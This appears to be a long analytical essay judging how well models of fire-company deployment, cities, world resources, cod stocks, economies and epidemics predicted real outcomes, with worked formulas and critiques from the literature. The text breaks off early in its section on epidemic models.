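Here *D* is the average distance that the nearest available company travels to an alarm, *A* is the area of the district, *n* is the number of companies stationed there, *b* is the average number out on calls, and *k* is a constant. Each available company covers an area of *A*/(*n* − *b*), and the distance across an area grows with the square root of the area. Removing one of nine available companies therefore lengthens the average trip by about 6% (the square root of 9/8 is 1.06), while removing one of four lengthens it by about 15%.

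The formula therefore predicts that closing a company lengthens trips only slightly where companies are dense. But New York had put most companies where it had most fires, and the formula depends on how many are available. On a summer evening about half the companies in the Bronx were typically out, so an analyst had to enter the evening figures to get the right answer. If a district has eight companies and four are out, closing one lengthens trips by 15%, rather than the 7% calculated from all eight.

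Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978), in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, checked the square-root law against seven runs of the Bronx simulation. In a typical run, distance varied with the number of companies free at that moment raised to the power −0.501, almost exactly an inverse square root. For long-run averages, which matter more for a budget decision, the best-fitting power for ladder companies in the south Bronx was −0.622, which they judged close enough. At that power, closing one of four available companies lengthens trips by about 20%, compared with about 15% under the square-root law, so the law understated the effect of closures. They also assumed that the simulation's realism had already been established, though Kolesar and Blum had also used some field measurements.

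To turn distances into times, the team gave crews stopwatches, some of which firefighters threw against the firehouse walls. The surviving data fitted a simple physical model:

$$T = 2\sqrt{D/a}\ \text{ on short trips}, \qquad T = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{D}{v}\ \text{ on longer ones}$$

where *a* is the truck's acceleration and *v* its cruising speed. A truck on a short trip never reaches cruising speed, so a trip that is 15% longer takes only about 7% more time. The team's fiercest critics, the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, object in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, that eleven of the fifteen units timed were in Lower Manhattan and that none was an engine. Wolfe replies that the engines' odometers were too coarse, that the busiest companies had no time to keep records, and that satellite tracking has since confirmed the results. According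 to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, the insurance rating organisation ISO still uses the equation.

The firehouse-siting model, which the team finished in 1975, had a more serious weakness in that it ignored overlapping alarms, which leave the nearest company busy elsewhere. It chose individual stations to close by estimating travel times to every alarm box, weighted by past alarms. Walker (1974) explains in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* why such static models suited smaller cities. In Yonkers, just north of New York, two alarms were in progress at once less than 2% of the time, while Brooklyn could have 20 or 25 at once on a summer evening. The team first applied the siting model in cities like Yonkers, and New York then used it for later closures.

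A police model from the same institute assumed that each call needed one patrol car, though over 30% of New York's calls drew more. In a Brooklyn precinct in 1972, Ignall and colleagues still found its predictions very close to those of a detailed simulation. After the city shrank its patrol force in the late 1970s, this assumption led the model to seriously underestimate delays, and the police had to commission a new version.

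The team knowingly used response time as a stand-in for deaths and damage. Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed the problem in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, and a 1975 article by the team, quoted in Thomson's (2012) critique in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, says they presumed that faster responses would save lives and property by some unknown amount. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) tested that presumption on 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. In buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires already serious when the first company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. RAND's summary leaves it unclear whether this means five percentage points or 5% of an already small share. Even if it means percentage points, a closure that added a tenth of a mile would make only about one more fire in 200 serious by the time the first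 company arrived. The finding supports the team's presumption, but the direct harm from a slightly longer first trip was probably small. The study came after most of the closures and covers only the first company to arrive.

The city also had to choose between minimising total response time and equalising coverage. Walker imagines ten companies shared between two regions of equal size, one with many more fires. Putting eight in the busy region and two in the quiet one minimises total response time, while putting five in each equalises coverage. Under the square-root law, the eight-to-two split is best when the busy region has eight times as many alarms, and equal coverage would then make the average trip 14% longer. New York's method tended to favour equality. The analysts sorted districts into seven hazard classes and looked for companies to close in districts where responses were faster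 than in others of the same class. Thomson points out that responses were fast in those districts because the city had put companies where the fires were.

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. The changes, including the new dispatching rule, saved over $5 million a year according to Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1975), in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, or a little over 1% of the department's budget. More closures followed as the city ran out of money. The published counts differ:

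| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Kolesar | to 1978 | 24 company locations closed, 10 of the companies permanently disbanded |
| Thomson, citing the Wallaces | 1972–75 | 35 companies cut |
| Wallace and Wallace | from 1972 | about 10% of companies closed or permanently moved |
| Wolfe | 1965–77 | 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened (her borough figures add up to 21 opened) |

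Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a closure. In one case the fire department disbanded a ladder company to form another at the same address. In July 1975 it closed 21 companies and reopened them all within about two weeks. Differences in definition may not explain the whole gap between the counts of 10 and 28 disbanded companies.

The Wallaces argue that the cuts spread the fires. In their account, weaker cover let fires destroy more buildings, owners abandoned the ones nearby, and fire and abandonment then moved from block to block like a disease. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) traces an outbreak in Bushwick, Brooklyn, to this process. If they are right, the models failed because the analysts assumed a closed system. They took the number of alarms from past records, so in the models a closure could change how quickly a company reached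 a fire but not how many fires there were.

The evidence for the charge is mixed. Wolfe's figures imply that building fires rose by 28% in the Bronx between 1969 and 1976, compared with 17% in the rest of the city, and that by 1978 the Bronx had fewer than in 1969. But alarms had doubled citywide before any of these closures, and the Wallaces themselves date the contagion from 1968. Fire deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters. In 1976 there were 289, against the 340 that the Wallaces had projected. Citywide totals cannot settle a claim about particular neighbourhoods. Testing it would require comparing districts that lost companies with similar districts that kept them, which would be hard because the city chose where to cut.

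Accounts also differ on how far the models determined the cuts. The Wallaces say that one model was the sole basis for the 1972 and 1974 cuts. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says the changes were "partially" based on its analysis. Green and Kolesar call the models influential but acknowledge that some of the other considerations were openly political. The team had also proposed putting more crews on duty in the evening, when fires peaked, but the firefighters' union blocked the proposal.

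Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010) revived the charge for a wider audience and added that O'Hagan chose closures to please politicians and punish opponents. Wolfe replies that Flood cites no internal department documents as evidence of these motives. She also disputes his most striking claim, that one Bronx neighbourhood went from 836 buildings in 1970 to nine in 1980. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeats the claim, but the census records 836 homes there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. The destruction was still real, since by Wolfe's own count 38 Bronx census tracts lost at least half their homes.

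On this record, RAND's simulation was useful for dispatching, and the square-root law was a fair approximation. The siting model was a poor guide to the busiest parts of New York because it ignored the overlapping alarms that had led the city to hire RAND.

### Simulated cities

Forrester, an engineer, began modelling cities after talking with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. His *Urban Dynamics* (1969) presents a system-dynamics model of a city on a fixed area of land, with stocks of businesses, housing and people. Businesses and buildings age. People move in when the city is more attractive than the world outside and leave when it is less so. The simulated city starts on nearly empty land, grows until the land is full, then stagnates with ageing industry, too much poor housing and too few jobs.

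Forrester then tested policies in the model. Building low-cost housing made the simulated city worse off, because the housing took land from new firms and drew in poor people who could not find work. Demolishing slum housing and encouraging new business gave better results. These conditional predictions depended heavily on where he had drawn the model's boundary. The outside world could supply or absorb any number of people without changing, so a policy that drove poor families out could improve the simulated city, and the model left out what happened to them elsewhere. It also had no suburbs, and Forrester set most of the numbers by judgement instead of estimating them from data. The model was still useful for making the point that cheap housing without jobs may attract people to a place that cannot employ them, but a mayor could not use it to estimate how large the effect would be in Boston.

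Planning agencies had spent heavily on large statistical and simulation models of land use, housing and transport. "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), by the planner Douglass Lee, listed seven "sins" of these models. They tried to represent a whole city at once and serve every purpose (hypercomprehensiveness), yet their results were too coarse for the decisions officials had to make (grossness). They needed more data than anyone could collect (hungriness). Their equations often did not represent the behaviour that modellers said they did (wrongheadedness). They had so many interacting parts that nobody could follow them, and modellers patched the results by hand (complicatedness). Computers added errors through rounding and repeated approximation (mechanicalness). The models also cost too much (expensiveness). Lee wanted modellers to start from a particular policy problem and build the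 simplest model that would help with it.

The fire project largely bears him out. Green and Kolesar say that the firehouse-siting model was the team's simplest, most influential and most enduring. They describe much of the more elegant work as partly a "side payment" to researchers who needed publications. In *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, Chaiken (1977) followed six of these small models for 18 months and found that over half the agencies that acquired them used them. But simplicity also made it easy to carry the siting model over from Yonkers to Brooklyn, where its main assumption no longer held.

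Britton Harris, a pioneer of urban modelling, replied to Lee in a journal symposium in 1994. He defended large models, arguing that planners need to work out a plan's consequences before building, and that in a city those consequences run through transport, housing and jobs together. A new railway changes where people want to live, which changes how many of them use the railway. A model of the railway alone would treat that demand as fixed. By 1994 computers had become far cheaper and digital maps common, which weakened Lee's complaints about cost, data and arithmetic, but not those about complexity and equations that misrepresent behaviour. Harris's argument justifies a large model only when the interactions are strong enough to change the decision, and a planner can often use a small model to find out whether they are.

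### *The Limits to Growth*

Forrester next sketched a model of the world for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials. A team at MIT under Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3 and described the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). World3 tracks population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources for the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As industry uses up the easily reached resources, it has to put more of its capital into extracting the rest, leaving less to replace worn-out machines. Pollution harms crops and health after a delay. Such delays let the simulated world grow past what it can sustain before anything slows it down.

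In the standard run, which assumed no major change in policy, resources became scarce and industry collapsed during the twenty-first century, followed by population. When the team doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Runs that added better technology without limiting growth also ended in decline. The simulated world became stable when the team combined technology with limits on births and industrial capital.

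The book said that its graphs were not exact predictions, and it stated its main conclusion conditionally: if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. Many readers nevertheless took it to have predicted that oil would run out by 1992. The figure came from a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use and use grows at a rate *r*, they last

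$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

years. Known oil would have lasted 31 years at constant use, but only 20 with use growing at 3.9% a year. With five times as much oil, the answer rises only to 50 years. The table showed how quickly exponential growth uses up even a large stock. It was a forecast only for someone who believed that use would keep growing at that rate and that prospectors would find nothing more.

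Economists objected mainly that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce its price rises, so mining companies look for more, manufacturers switch to aluminium, and scrap dealers recycle. Robert Solow argued along these lines in 1973. In the same year William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier world model because nobody had checked its relationships against data. A group at the University of Sussex reran World3 with steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control, and the collapse receded or disappeared. The critics were disputing the assumptions of fixed behaviour and stable relationships, and the Sussex result showed that the standard run depended on them.

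The objection is much stronger for copper than for pollution. A mining company gains by finding more copper, but a power station that emits carbon dioxide pays nothing for the damage unless a government makes it pay. Prices also do not remove the delays. The economists showed that collapse does not follow from finite resources alone, but not that societies would respond in time to damage that has no price.

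In 2008, Graham Turner compared World3 with thirty years of data and found that the data followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found the closest matches with two other scenarios, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technical progress. The world later collapses in the first and declines much more gently in the second, but both fit the data because they had hardly diverged by then. The match is therefore little evidence about collapse. To show predictive skill, World3 would also need to fit the data better than a simple extrapolation of past growth. The model was useful for exploring how growth, delays and limits interact, but it gives no sound basis for dating a crisis.

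### The northern cod

Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977, after foreign fleets had badly depleted the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Its fisheries department aimed to let boats take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which should have allowed the cod to recover. That rule requires an estimate of how many fish there are. The scientists reconstructed each year's brood backwards from the catch:

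$$N_{a} = N_{a+1}\,e^{M} + C_{a}\,e^{M/2}$$

Here *N* is the number of fish alive at age *a*, *C* is the number caught at that age, and *M* is the rate of death from other causes, which they usually set at 0.2 a year. The number alive last year equals the number alive now plus those caught and those that died naturally. The calculation works well for broods that boats have largely fished out. It is weakest for the current year, the one that matters for the quota, because most of those fish are still in the sea and it needs a starting figure from elsewhere.

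The department took that figure partly from research surveys and partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Catch rates were a poor measure of abundance because skippers looked for dense shoals, with steadily better electronics, and cod continued to gather in dense shoals as their total number fell. An hour's trawling could bring in as many fish as before from a much smaller stock. Overestimating the stock made the quota too high. For example, if scientists allowed a catch of 200,000 tonnes from an estimated million, but the stock was really 500,000 tonnes, boats would take two-fifths of the fish instead of the intended fifth. The records also missed many young fish that crews threw overboard, so the reconstruction began from catches that were too low.

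Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets near the coast and could not follow the shoals out to sea, complained during the 1980s that cod were becoming scarce. Biologists working for them criticised the official estimates in 1986. In 1989 the department's scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock and that the fishing rate had been far above its target. Keeping to the target would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government, facing the loss of thousands of jobs, set it at 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, putting some 30,000 people out of work.

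Researchers still disagree about what caused the final collapse. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone explained it. Others give more weight to unusually cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. If natural deaths did rise sharply, the fixed value of *M* was wrong as well, although heavy fishing would still have left the stock vulnerable to a bad year.

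The model was largely to blame for the quotas of the early and middle 1980s, when officials believed they were being cautious. It was less to blame for those after 1989, when ministers had a far lower estimate and chose to reduce the catch gradually. For years, officials could have checked the trawlers' figures against the surveys and the inshore catches. The department could have based quotas on the more pessimistic evidence until scientists had worked out why the figures differed, though some income would have been lost if the trawlers' figures had turned out to be right.

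## Economic models compared with what economies did

Statistical offices publish figures for output, prices and unemployment every few months, so economic forecasts can soon be checked. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) reports that one-year-ahead growth forecasts for rich countries by the IMF, the OECD and private forecasters typically miss by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Those economies usually grow by between 1% and 3% a year, so an error of that size is large. Forecasters do tolerably well in ordinary years and badly in recessions, a difference that the average hides and that matters a good deal to governments.

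### Equation-based models and the inflation of the 1970s

By the late 1960s the Federal Reserve, several universities and a few private firms had statistical models of the American economy with a few dozen to several hundred equations. The equations related household spending to income, investment to sales and interest rates, and wages to unemployment. A computer solved them together to forecast output, jobs and prices for the next two or three years. These models had not clearly beaten simple forecasting methods even before the troubles of the 1970s. In 1972 the economist Charles Nelson compared the FRB-MIT-Penn model with equations that predicted each variable from its own past alone. The simple equations were more accurate for most variables in years that had not been used for fitting.

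Inflation and unemployment both rose in the United States in the mid-1970s, although the large models implied that high inflation would come with low unemployment. Consumer prices rose by 3.4% in 1972, 8.7% in 1973 and 12.3% in 1974, while unemployment climbed from 4.6% in October 1973 to 9% in May 1975. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote a few years later that, according to all these models, the period's inflationary policies should have brought the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s. Unemployment was in fact the highest since the 1930s, which they called "econometric failure on a grand scale".

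Critics of the models said their forecasts missed the inflation of the 1970s because behaviour had changed. Workers and firms had come to expect inflation, in line with the Lucas critique. Defenders of the models blamed shocks. Harvests failed, and oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of crude between October 1973 and January 1974. Alan Blinder later traced the jump in inflation mainly to food, energy and the end of the price controls that President Nixon had imposed in 1971.

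Price records give a rough idea of how much food and energy shocks and changed expectations each contributed to inflation. During 1973 food prices rose by 20% and energy prices by 17%, while other prices rose by only 4.7%, so the shocks explain most of that year's jump. Other prices then rose by 11.1% in 1974, as firms passed on their fuel costs and raised prices that the government had been holding down. By 1976 the surge was over, but prices other than food and energy were still rising by 6% a year, compared with 3% in 1972, even though unemployment had risen from under 6% to nearly 8%. Changed expectations are the most likely reason that inflation did not fall back to 3%, although the shocks had helped to change them and price controls had made the 1972 figure artificially low. The economists Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue that loose monetary policy had also helped to push up the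 price of oil, which makes the causes harder to separate.

The models therefore failed to predict the sudden surge because they assumed a closed system, and the lasting rise because they assumed fixed behaviour. Modellers could partly correct both faults. Robert Gordon added expected inflation, food and energy prices, and the controls to the old equation. It then tracked the decade well, but he made these changes already knowing what had happened.

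### DSGE models and the crisis of 2008

Lucas and his allies wanted to build models from people's aims and plans, which they thought would be more stable when policy changed than past spending patterns had been. Central banks gradually adopted the resulting dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. The models are dynamic because households and firms plan ahead, stochastic because random shocks affect the economy, and in general equilibrium because prices and plans must be consistent across all markets.

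In the simplest version, and leaving uncertainty aside, a household plans its spending so that

$$\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t} = \beta\,(1 + r_t)$$

where *c* is spending in each quarter, *r* is the interest rate after inflation, and *β* is the weight the household gives to next quarter relative to this one. If *β* is 0.99 and the interest rate is 1% a quarter, spending stays level. If the central bank raises the rate to 2%, the household plans to spend about 1% more next quarter than this quarter, and it makes room for that by cutting back now. Firms can change their prices only occasionally, so they set them with future costs in mind. Everyone understands how the model economy works, and their forecasts are right on average.

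Shocks to productivity, government spending or interest rates push the model economy off its steady path, and it gradually returns. Modellers usually solve the equations by approximating their curves with straight lines near that path. This makes the computing manageable, but it also means that, in the model, a shock three times as large has exactly three times the effect.

In late October 2007, most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee expected the American economy to grow by 1.8% to 2.5% in 2008 and unemployment to be below 5% at the end of that year. The economy shrank by more than 2%, and unemployment averaged 6.9% in the last quarter. The committee relied on several models and on judgement, so the error was not due to DSGE models alone. Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters compared the forecasts of six models, some of them DSGE models, with those of professional forecasters around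 five American recessions, including this one. On average, the models were nearly as accurate as the professionals, although they used far less data.

Critics considered the failure to predict the 2008 financial crisis much worse than an ordinary forecasting error. Fagiolo and Roventini (2012), in *Macroeconomic Policy in DSGE and Agent-Based Models*, call the crisis a natural experiment that showed the whole modelling framework to be inadequate. They and others object to using one average person to represent everyone. Suppose one household has no debt and another, with the same income, owes six times that income. Their average debt is three times income, which a typical household can manage, so a model with one average household shows no danger. But the second household may default when interest rates rise.

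Typical models of the period also had a simplified financial sector. They assumed that people could insure against every risk, and they included no banks that could fail. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that the straight-line solution would have weakened the warning even if the models had included such banks. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans and £5 of its owners' money. It can absorb a loss of £2 and carry on lending, but a loss of £6 makes it insolvent, and the damage is then far more than the threefold increase that a straight-line solution would imply.

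Defenders of these models reply that crises are hard for any model to predict, and that forecasters who used other methods also missed this one. That is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody predicted the date. It is a weaker answer for a central bank that wanted to know in 2006 what would happen if house prices fell by a fifth, because a model without mortgages or fragile banks could not give a useful conditional prediction.

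Their second reply is that the models have changed. Modellers have since added banks with limited capital, households with different wealth, and people who learn by trial and error. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) review the results in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. One study found that models with financial frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones, so a forecaster has to know which kind of period is coming. Two others found that the frictions did not necessarily improve forecasts. Models with varied households have helped to explain how policy works, but as of 2022 economists had rarely used them to forecast.

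### A simulated Austria

Agent-based modellers start with separate households and firms. The idea is older than DSGE. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces it to Barbara Bergmann's 1974 model, which had workers, firms, a bank and a government, and fitted American statistics for 1967 to 1970. Few modellers connected such simulations to real data again until recently. Poledna and colleagues built the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models at forecasting a national economy.

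The model represents every person and business in Austria, with about 4.7 million people in the labour force, 4.1 million outside it, and over half a million firms in 62 industries. It takes these numbers from census and business records, the inputs needed for each product from national tables of what each industry buys from the others, and tax rates and benefits from government accounts. Each step of the model covers three months.

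1. Everyone forecasts growth and inflation with a simple rule that predicts next quarter's figure from the latest one. They re-estimate the rule as new figures arrive.
2. Firms use these forecasts to set prices and decide how much to make. They then look for loans and workers. The bank refuses to lend if its own capital is too low or the borrower is too deep in debt.
3. Firms produce from labour, machinery and materials in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any one of them limits output.
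4. Customers visit firms at random, with larger and cheaper firms more likely to get a visit. Households spend about 94% of their expected disposable income on consumption. A firm that cannot sell its stock keeps it and tends to produce less next time.
5. The program updates everyone's accounts. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt, which can cost its workers their wages, its suppliers their sales and the bank its loan.

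Adding up all the transactions gives GDP. The team started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each and averaged the runs to forecast up to three years ahead. They compared these forecasts with those from a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area, and from a baseline that predicts each variable from its own previous value. In the table below, a minus sign means a smaller error than the baseline's. The three figures in each cell are for one quarter, one year and three years ahead.

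| Variable | Baseline's typical error (% or percentage points) | Agent-based model's error relative to baseline | DSGE model's error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.52 / 1.26 / 2.89 | −2% / +6% / +3% | −1% / +8% / −4% |
| Inflation | 0.30 / 0.28 / 0.25 | 0% / −2% / 0% | +14% / +10% / +15% |
| Household consumption | 0.52 / 1.14 / 2.74 | +16% / +2% / −20% | −8% / −31% / −49% |
| Investment | 1.18 / 2.91 / 6.01 | +4% / +5% / +6% | +2% / +11% / 0% |
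| Interest rate | 0.03 / 0.11 / 0.20 | +4% / −2% / 0% | +148% / +201% / +180% |

The three methods tied on GDP. The DSGE model was much worse on interest rates and looked much better on consumption, but even its 49% advantage on consumption could be due to chance, because ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods. For the same reason, the ties do not prove that the methods are equally good.

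The agent-based model would have looked more accurate against a different baseline. The team also compared it with a statistical model that predicts eight variables from one another. Such models often forecast poorly because they have so many numbers to estimate. The agent-based model's error for GDP three years ahead was 49% smaller than the statistical model's, but 3% larger than that of the one-variable rule.

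The model may have tied with the one-variable rule partly because its simulated people forecast with a similar rule. Poledna and colleagues explain that growth in the model tends to follow what these people expect unless something disturbs it. The millions of agents may therefore contribute little to the headline forecast. They are also less varied than their number suggests, because they all share one forecast and pay the same average rate of income tax.

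Much of the error came from outside Austria. When the team gave the model the actual later figures for exports, imports and government spending, its typical error for GDP three years ahead fell from about 3% to 1.3%. The DSGE model's error fell to about 1% when it was given the trade figures alone. Forecasters don't have those figures in advance, and because Austria's exports are worth half of its GDP, treating its economy as a closed system makes forecasts much less accurate. The main test was also easier than real forecasting in one respect, since the team used revised data, including industry tables that Austria publishes four or five years late.

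The simulation's detail about industries is useful to officials who want to know which ones will suffer. Its error for construction one quarter ahead was 24% smaller than that of a statistical model of the industries, but its error for real estate was 39% larger one quarter ahead and 271% larger three years ahead. Poledna and colleagues explain that the real estate figures largely reflect how statisticians estimate the rent that owners would pay for their own homes, which the simulation does not represent.

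Other teams have extended the design. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) adds housing and more varied households, and calibrates the model for all 38 OECD countries. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) provides software for running the model. Hommes and Poledna strengthened the link between finance and the rest of the economy, then tested the model on the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis and the Covid-19 crisis. It generally predicted them significantly better than the statistical and DSGE models they compared it with. This is encouraging, but they already knew about these crises when they designed the link.

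Jaraiz instead tested how little a model needs. His model has about 2,000 workers, takes nearly all its data from a single table of trade between industries, and has no forecasting rule for its agents. For five ordinary years in Austria, its average error was 0.42 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.48 of WIFO, a leading Austrian forecasting institute. Its average error for all nine years was 1.22 points, which matters because a finance ministry does not know beforehand whether the next year will be ordinary. The same program overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points and French growth by 2.8, so a result from Austria alone is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere.

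### Forecasts of the lockdowns

In spring 2020 governments closed whole industries, and no recent data showed what would follow. Statistical models that relied on past relationships were of little help, but a model of who supplies whom could at least trace the consequences. In April Poledna and colleagues estimated that Austria's lockdown, if it lasted until mid-May, would cut output for the year by slightly more than 6%. Output fell by 6.6%, but the match somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Austria locked down again in November, which their scenario did not include. They also expected growth of a little over 2.5% in 2021, while two of the main Austrian institutes forecast 2.6% and 2.3%. Actual growth was more than 4%.

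Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, modelled the British economy with industries as the agents. They first estimated how much each industry's labour supply and customer demand would fall, then traced the shortages through supply chains. The usual model assumes that every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so closing restaurants would stop a steelworks that buys meals for visitors. The team instead asked industry analysts which inputs each industry needed to keep running in the short term, so that in their model a steelworks could continue without restaurants but not without iron ore.

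A forecast made on 21 May 2020 put British GDP in the second quarter 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1%. A scenario that the Bank of England had published two weeks earlier implied a fall of about 27%. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Predicting the economic downturn during the pandemic*, the forecast also correctly showed wages falling less than profits because the government was paying firms to keep their staff, and including supply-chain disruption was key to its accuracy.

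This is one of the best results in the field, though the team published it when the quarter was more than half over, and it depended heavily on their estimates of the initial shock. The model suited the question for two reasons that did not apply in 2007. Firms cannot redesign their products or find new suppliers within a few months, so it was reasonable to assume fixed behaviour, and the government had announced the cause of the recession.

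### The Bank of England's housing market

The Bank of England used an agent-based model to study how restricting mortgages that are large relative to income would affect house prices and lending. A household earning £40,000 can borrow £180,000 from a bank that lends up to 4.5 times income, but only £140,000 if the limit is 3.5 times. Such a limit affects a first-time buyer in London far more than a retired owner in Wales, so an average household is a poor guide to its effects.

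Rafa Baptista and colleagues published the model in 2016. Its households differ in age, income and wealth, and they rent, buy, move or invest in homes to let. Buyers bid for homes, and sellers who find no buyer lower their price. When prices have been rising, households expect them to rise further and bid more, so booms and busts can start without an outside shock. The team tested a rule that allowed no more than 15% of new mortgages to be 3.5 times income or above. The rule dampened the swings in lending and prices. A larger buy-to-let sector made price swings bigger.

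Central banks in Denmark, Italy and Spain have since adapted the model to their own markets. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results, which consistently show that such limits calm the market, affect first-time buyers most and can spill over into buy-to-let purchases and rents. The models share a design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been built independently. They also leave out the rest of the economy, so they cannot show a fall in house prices leading to job losses. A 2025 version built partly at the Bank of England fixes this by joining the housing market to a model of the whole economy.

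These studies compare a simulated market that has the limit with one that does not, but nobody can observe what Britain would have done without the limit. Researchers could run a more demanding test because Britain introduced a real limit in 2014, at 4.5 times income. They could calibrate the model on data up to 2013 and compare its predictions for each type of buyer with lenders' later records. Until the model passes that test, it is a good way to find side effects that officials might overlook, but its estimates of their size are doubtful.

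### Objections and replies

Many economists remain unconvinced by agent-based models. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a 2022 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, argues that modellers make more choices than they can test. Its writer reviewed at least 100 agent-based papers in five years, was not sure that any were good, and found that many described their outputs at length but barely described their rules. The number of combinations grows very quickly. Trying ten values for each of five unknown numbers takes 100,000 runs, and doing the same for ten unknown numbers takes ten billion. A model with so much freedom can produce almost any pattern, as Poledna and colleagues acknowledge, so reproducing a few familiar features of an economy is little evidence that the model is right.

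Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, reply that an agent-based model need not be complicated. Schelling's model has only a few parameters, and modellers can often set the many parameters of larger models directly from data. A computer can search for values of the rest that bring the model's output closest to the recorded data. On testability, they distinguish between models that reproduce a general pattern, those that match aggregate figures, and those that match data on individuals, which they consider the most demanding standard. They think evidence should eventually decide between agent-based and conventional models where the two compete.

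The reply about parameters is persuasive for quantities such as tax rates or the number of bakeries, but less so for behaviour. No census records how a shopper chooses between two bakeries, so the modeller still has to invent that rule, and a good forecast of GDP hardly tests it. Comparing the model's forecasts with and without the rule would show whether it matters.

Axtell and Farmer also concede that a simulation needs a starting position for every household and firm, whereas a conventional model starts from published totals. Complete records of those positions rarely exist, so modellers have to invent ones that add up to the right totals. If the invented positions do not fit together, firms and households spend the first simulated months adjusting to one another, and this adjustment shows up in the forecast as if it were a change in the real economy. They call this an open problem that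 modellers must solve before they can use such models for regular forecasting. Farmer has since become more optimistic, and in *Quantitative agent-based models* (2025) he reviews models he helped to build and reports that some now predict as well as standard ones or better.

### Use at central banks

Central banks mostly use agent-based models for specific problems. In their survey, Borsos and colleagues count network models of banks as agent-based, and on that broad definition the European Central Bank has used them for years to study how one bank's losses spread to others. It has also used one to estimate how an abrupt move away from fossil fuels would affect banks, investment funds and insurers. Spain's central bank first included a model of contagion between banks in its financial stability report in autumn 2024. The Bank of England has used its housing model, along with other evidence,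 to assess the risks from buy-to-let lending.

Hungary's central bank has a housing model that covers all four million Hungarian households. Officials have used it to study limits on mortgages, support for families, building costs and utility bills. The programme of the 2025 ABM4Policy workshop lists new work on the model and a European Central Bank study of how insurers soften cash shortages at banks.

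The Bank of Canada adapted the Austrian model to its own economy and used it during the lockdowns and the supply shortages that followed. It was the first central bank to formally include agent-based models in its modelling strategy, as "specialty models" for possibilities too complex for its main models. *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the survey, still describes agent-based models as complements to other tools, with substantial room for improvement.

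Semi-structural models, which combine some economic theory with equations fitted to past data, are still the dominant choice for central banks' main forecasts, according to *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE)*, a page by the trade publication Central Banking. The page also reports that few main models include households that differ from one another. Most central banks use neither an agent-based nor a pure DSGE model for the main forecast. The Federal Reserve's semi-structural model, FRB/US, is the direct successor of the FRB-MIT-Penn model, with explicit expectations added.

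## Epidemic models compared with what outbreaks did

Central banks' main models now allow for people who revise their plans, but most epidemic models do not. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 studies of measures against Covid-19, only 38% of which tried to represent behaviour. Yet people usually take more care when an outbreak gets worse, or when a forecast alarms them.

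### The basic model

Most epidemic models descend from one that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. As *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* explains, people start out susceptible, catch the disease from infected people, and then leave the infected group by recovering or dying. The equations are

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

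where *s*, *i* and *r* are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and removed. If people are infectious for five days on average, *γ* is 0.2 a day. If each infected person would pass the disease to someone every two days in a wholly susceptible population, *β* is 0.5. One case then leads to *β*/*γ*, or 2.5, others at the start, a number known as *R*₀. The product *si* expresses even mixing, and the constant *β* expresses fixed behaviour.

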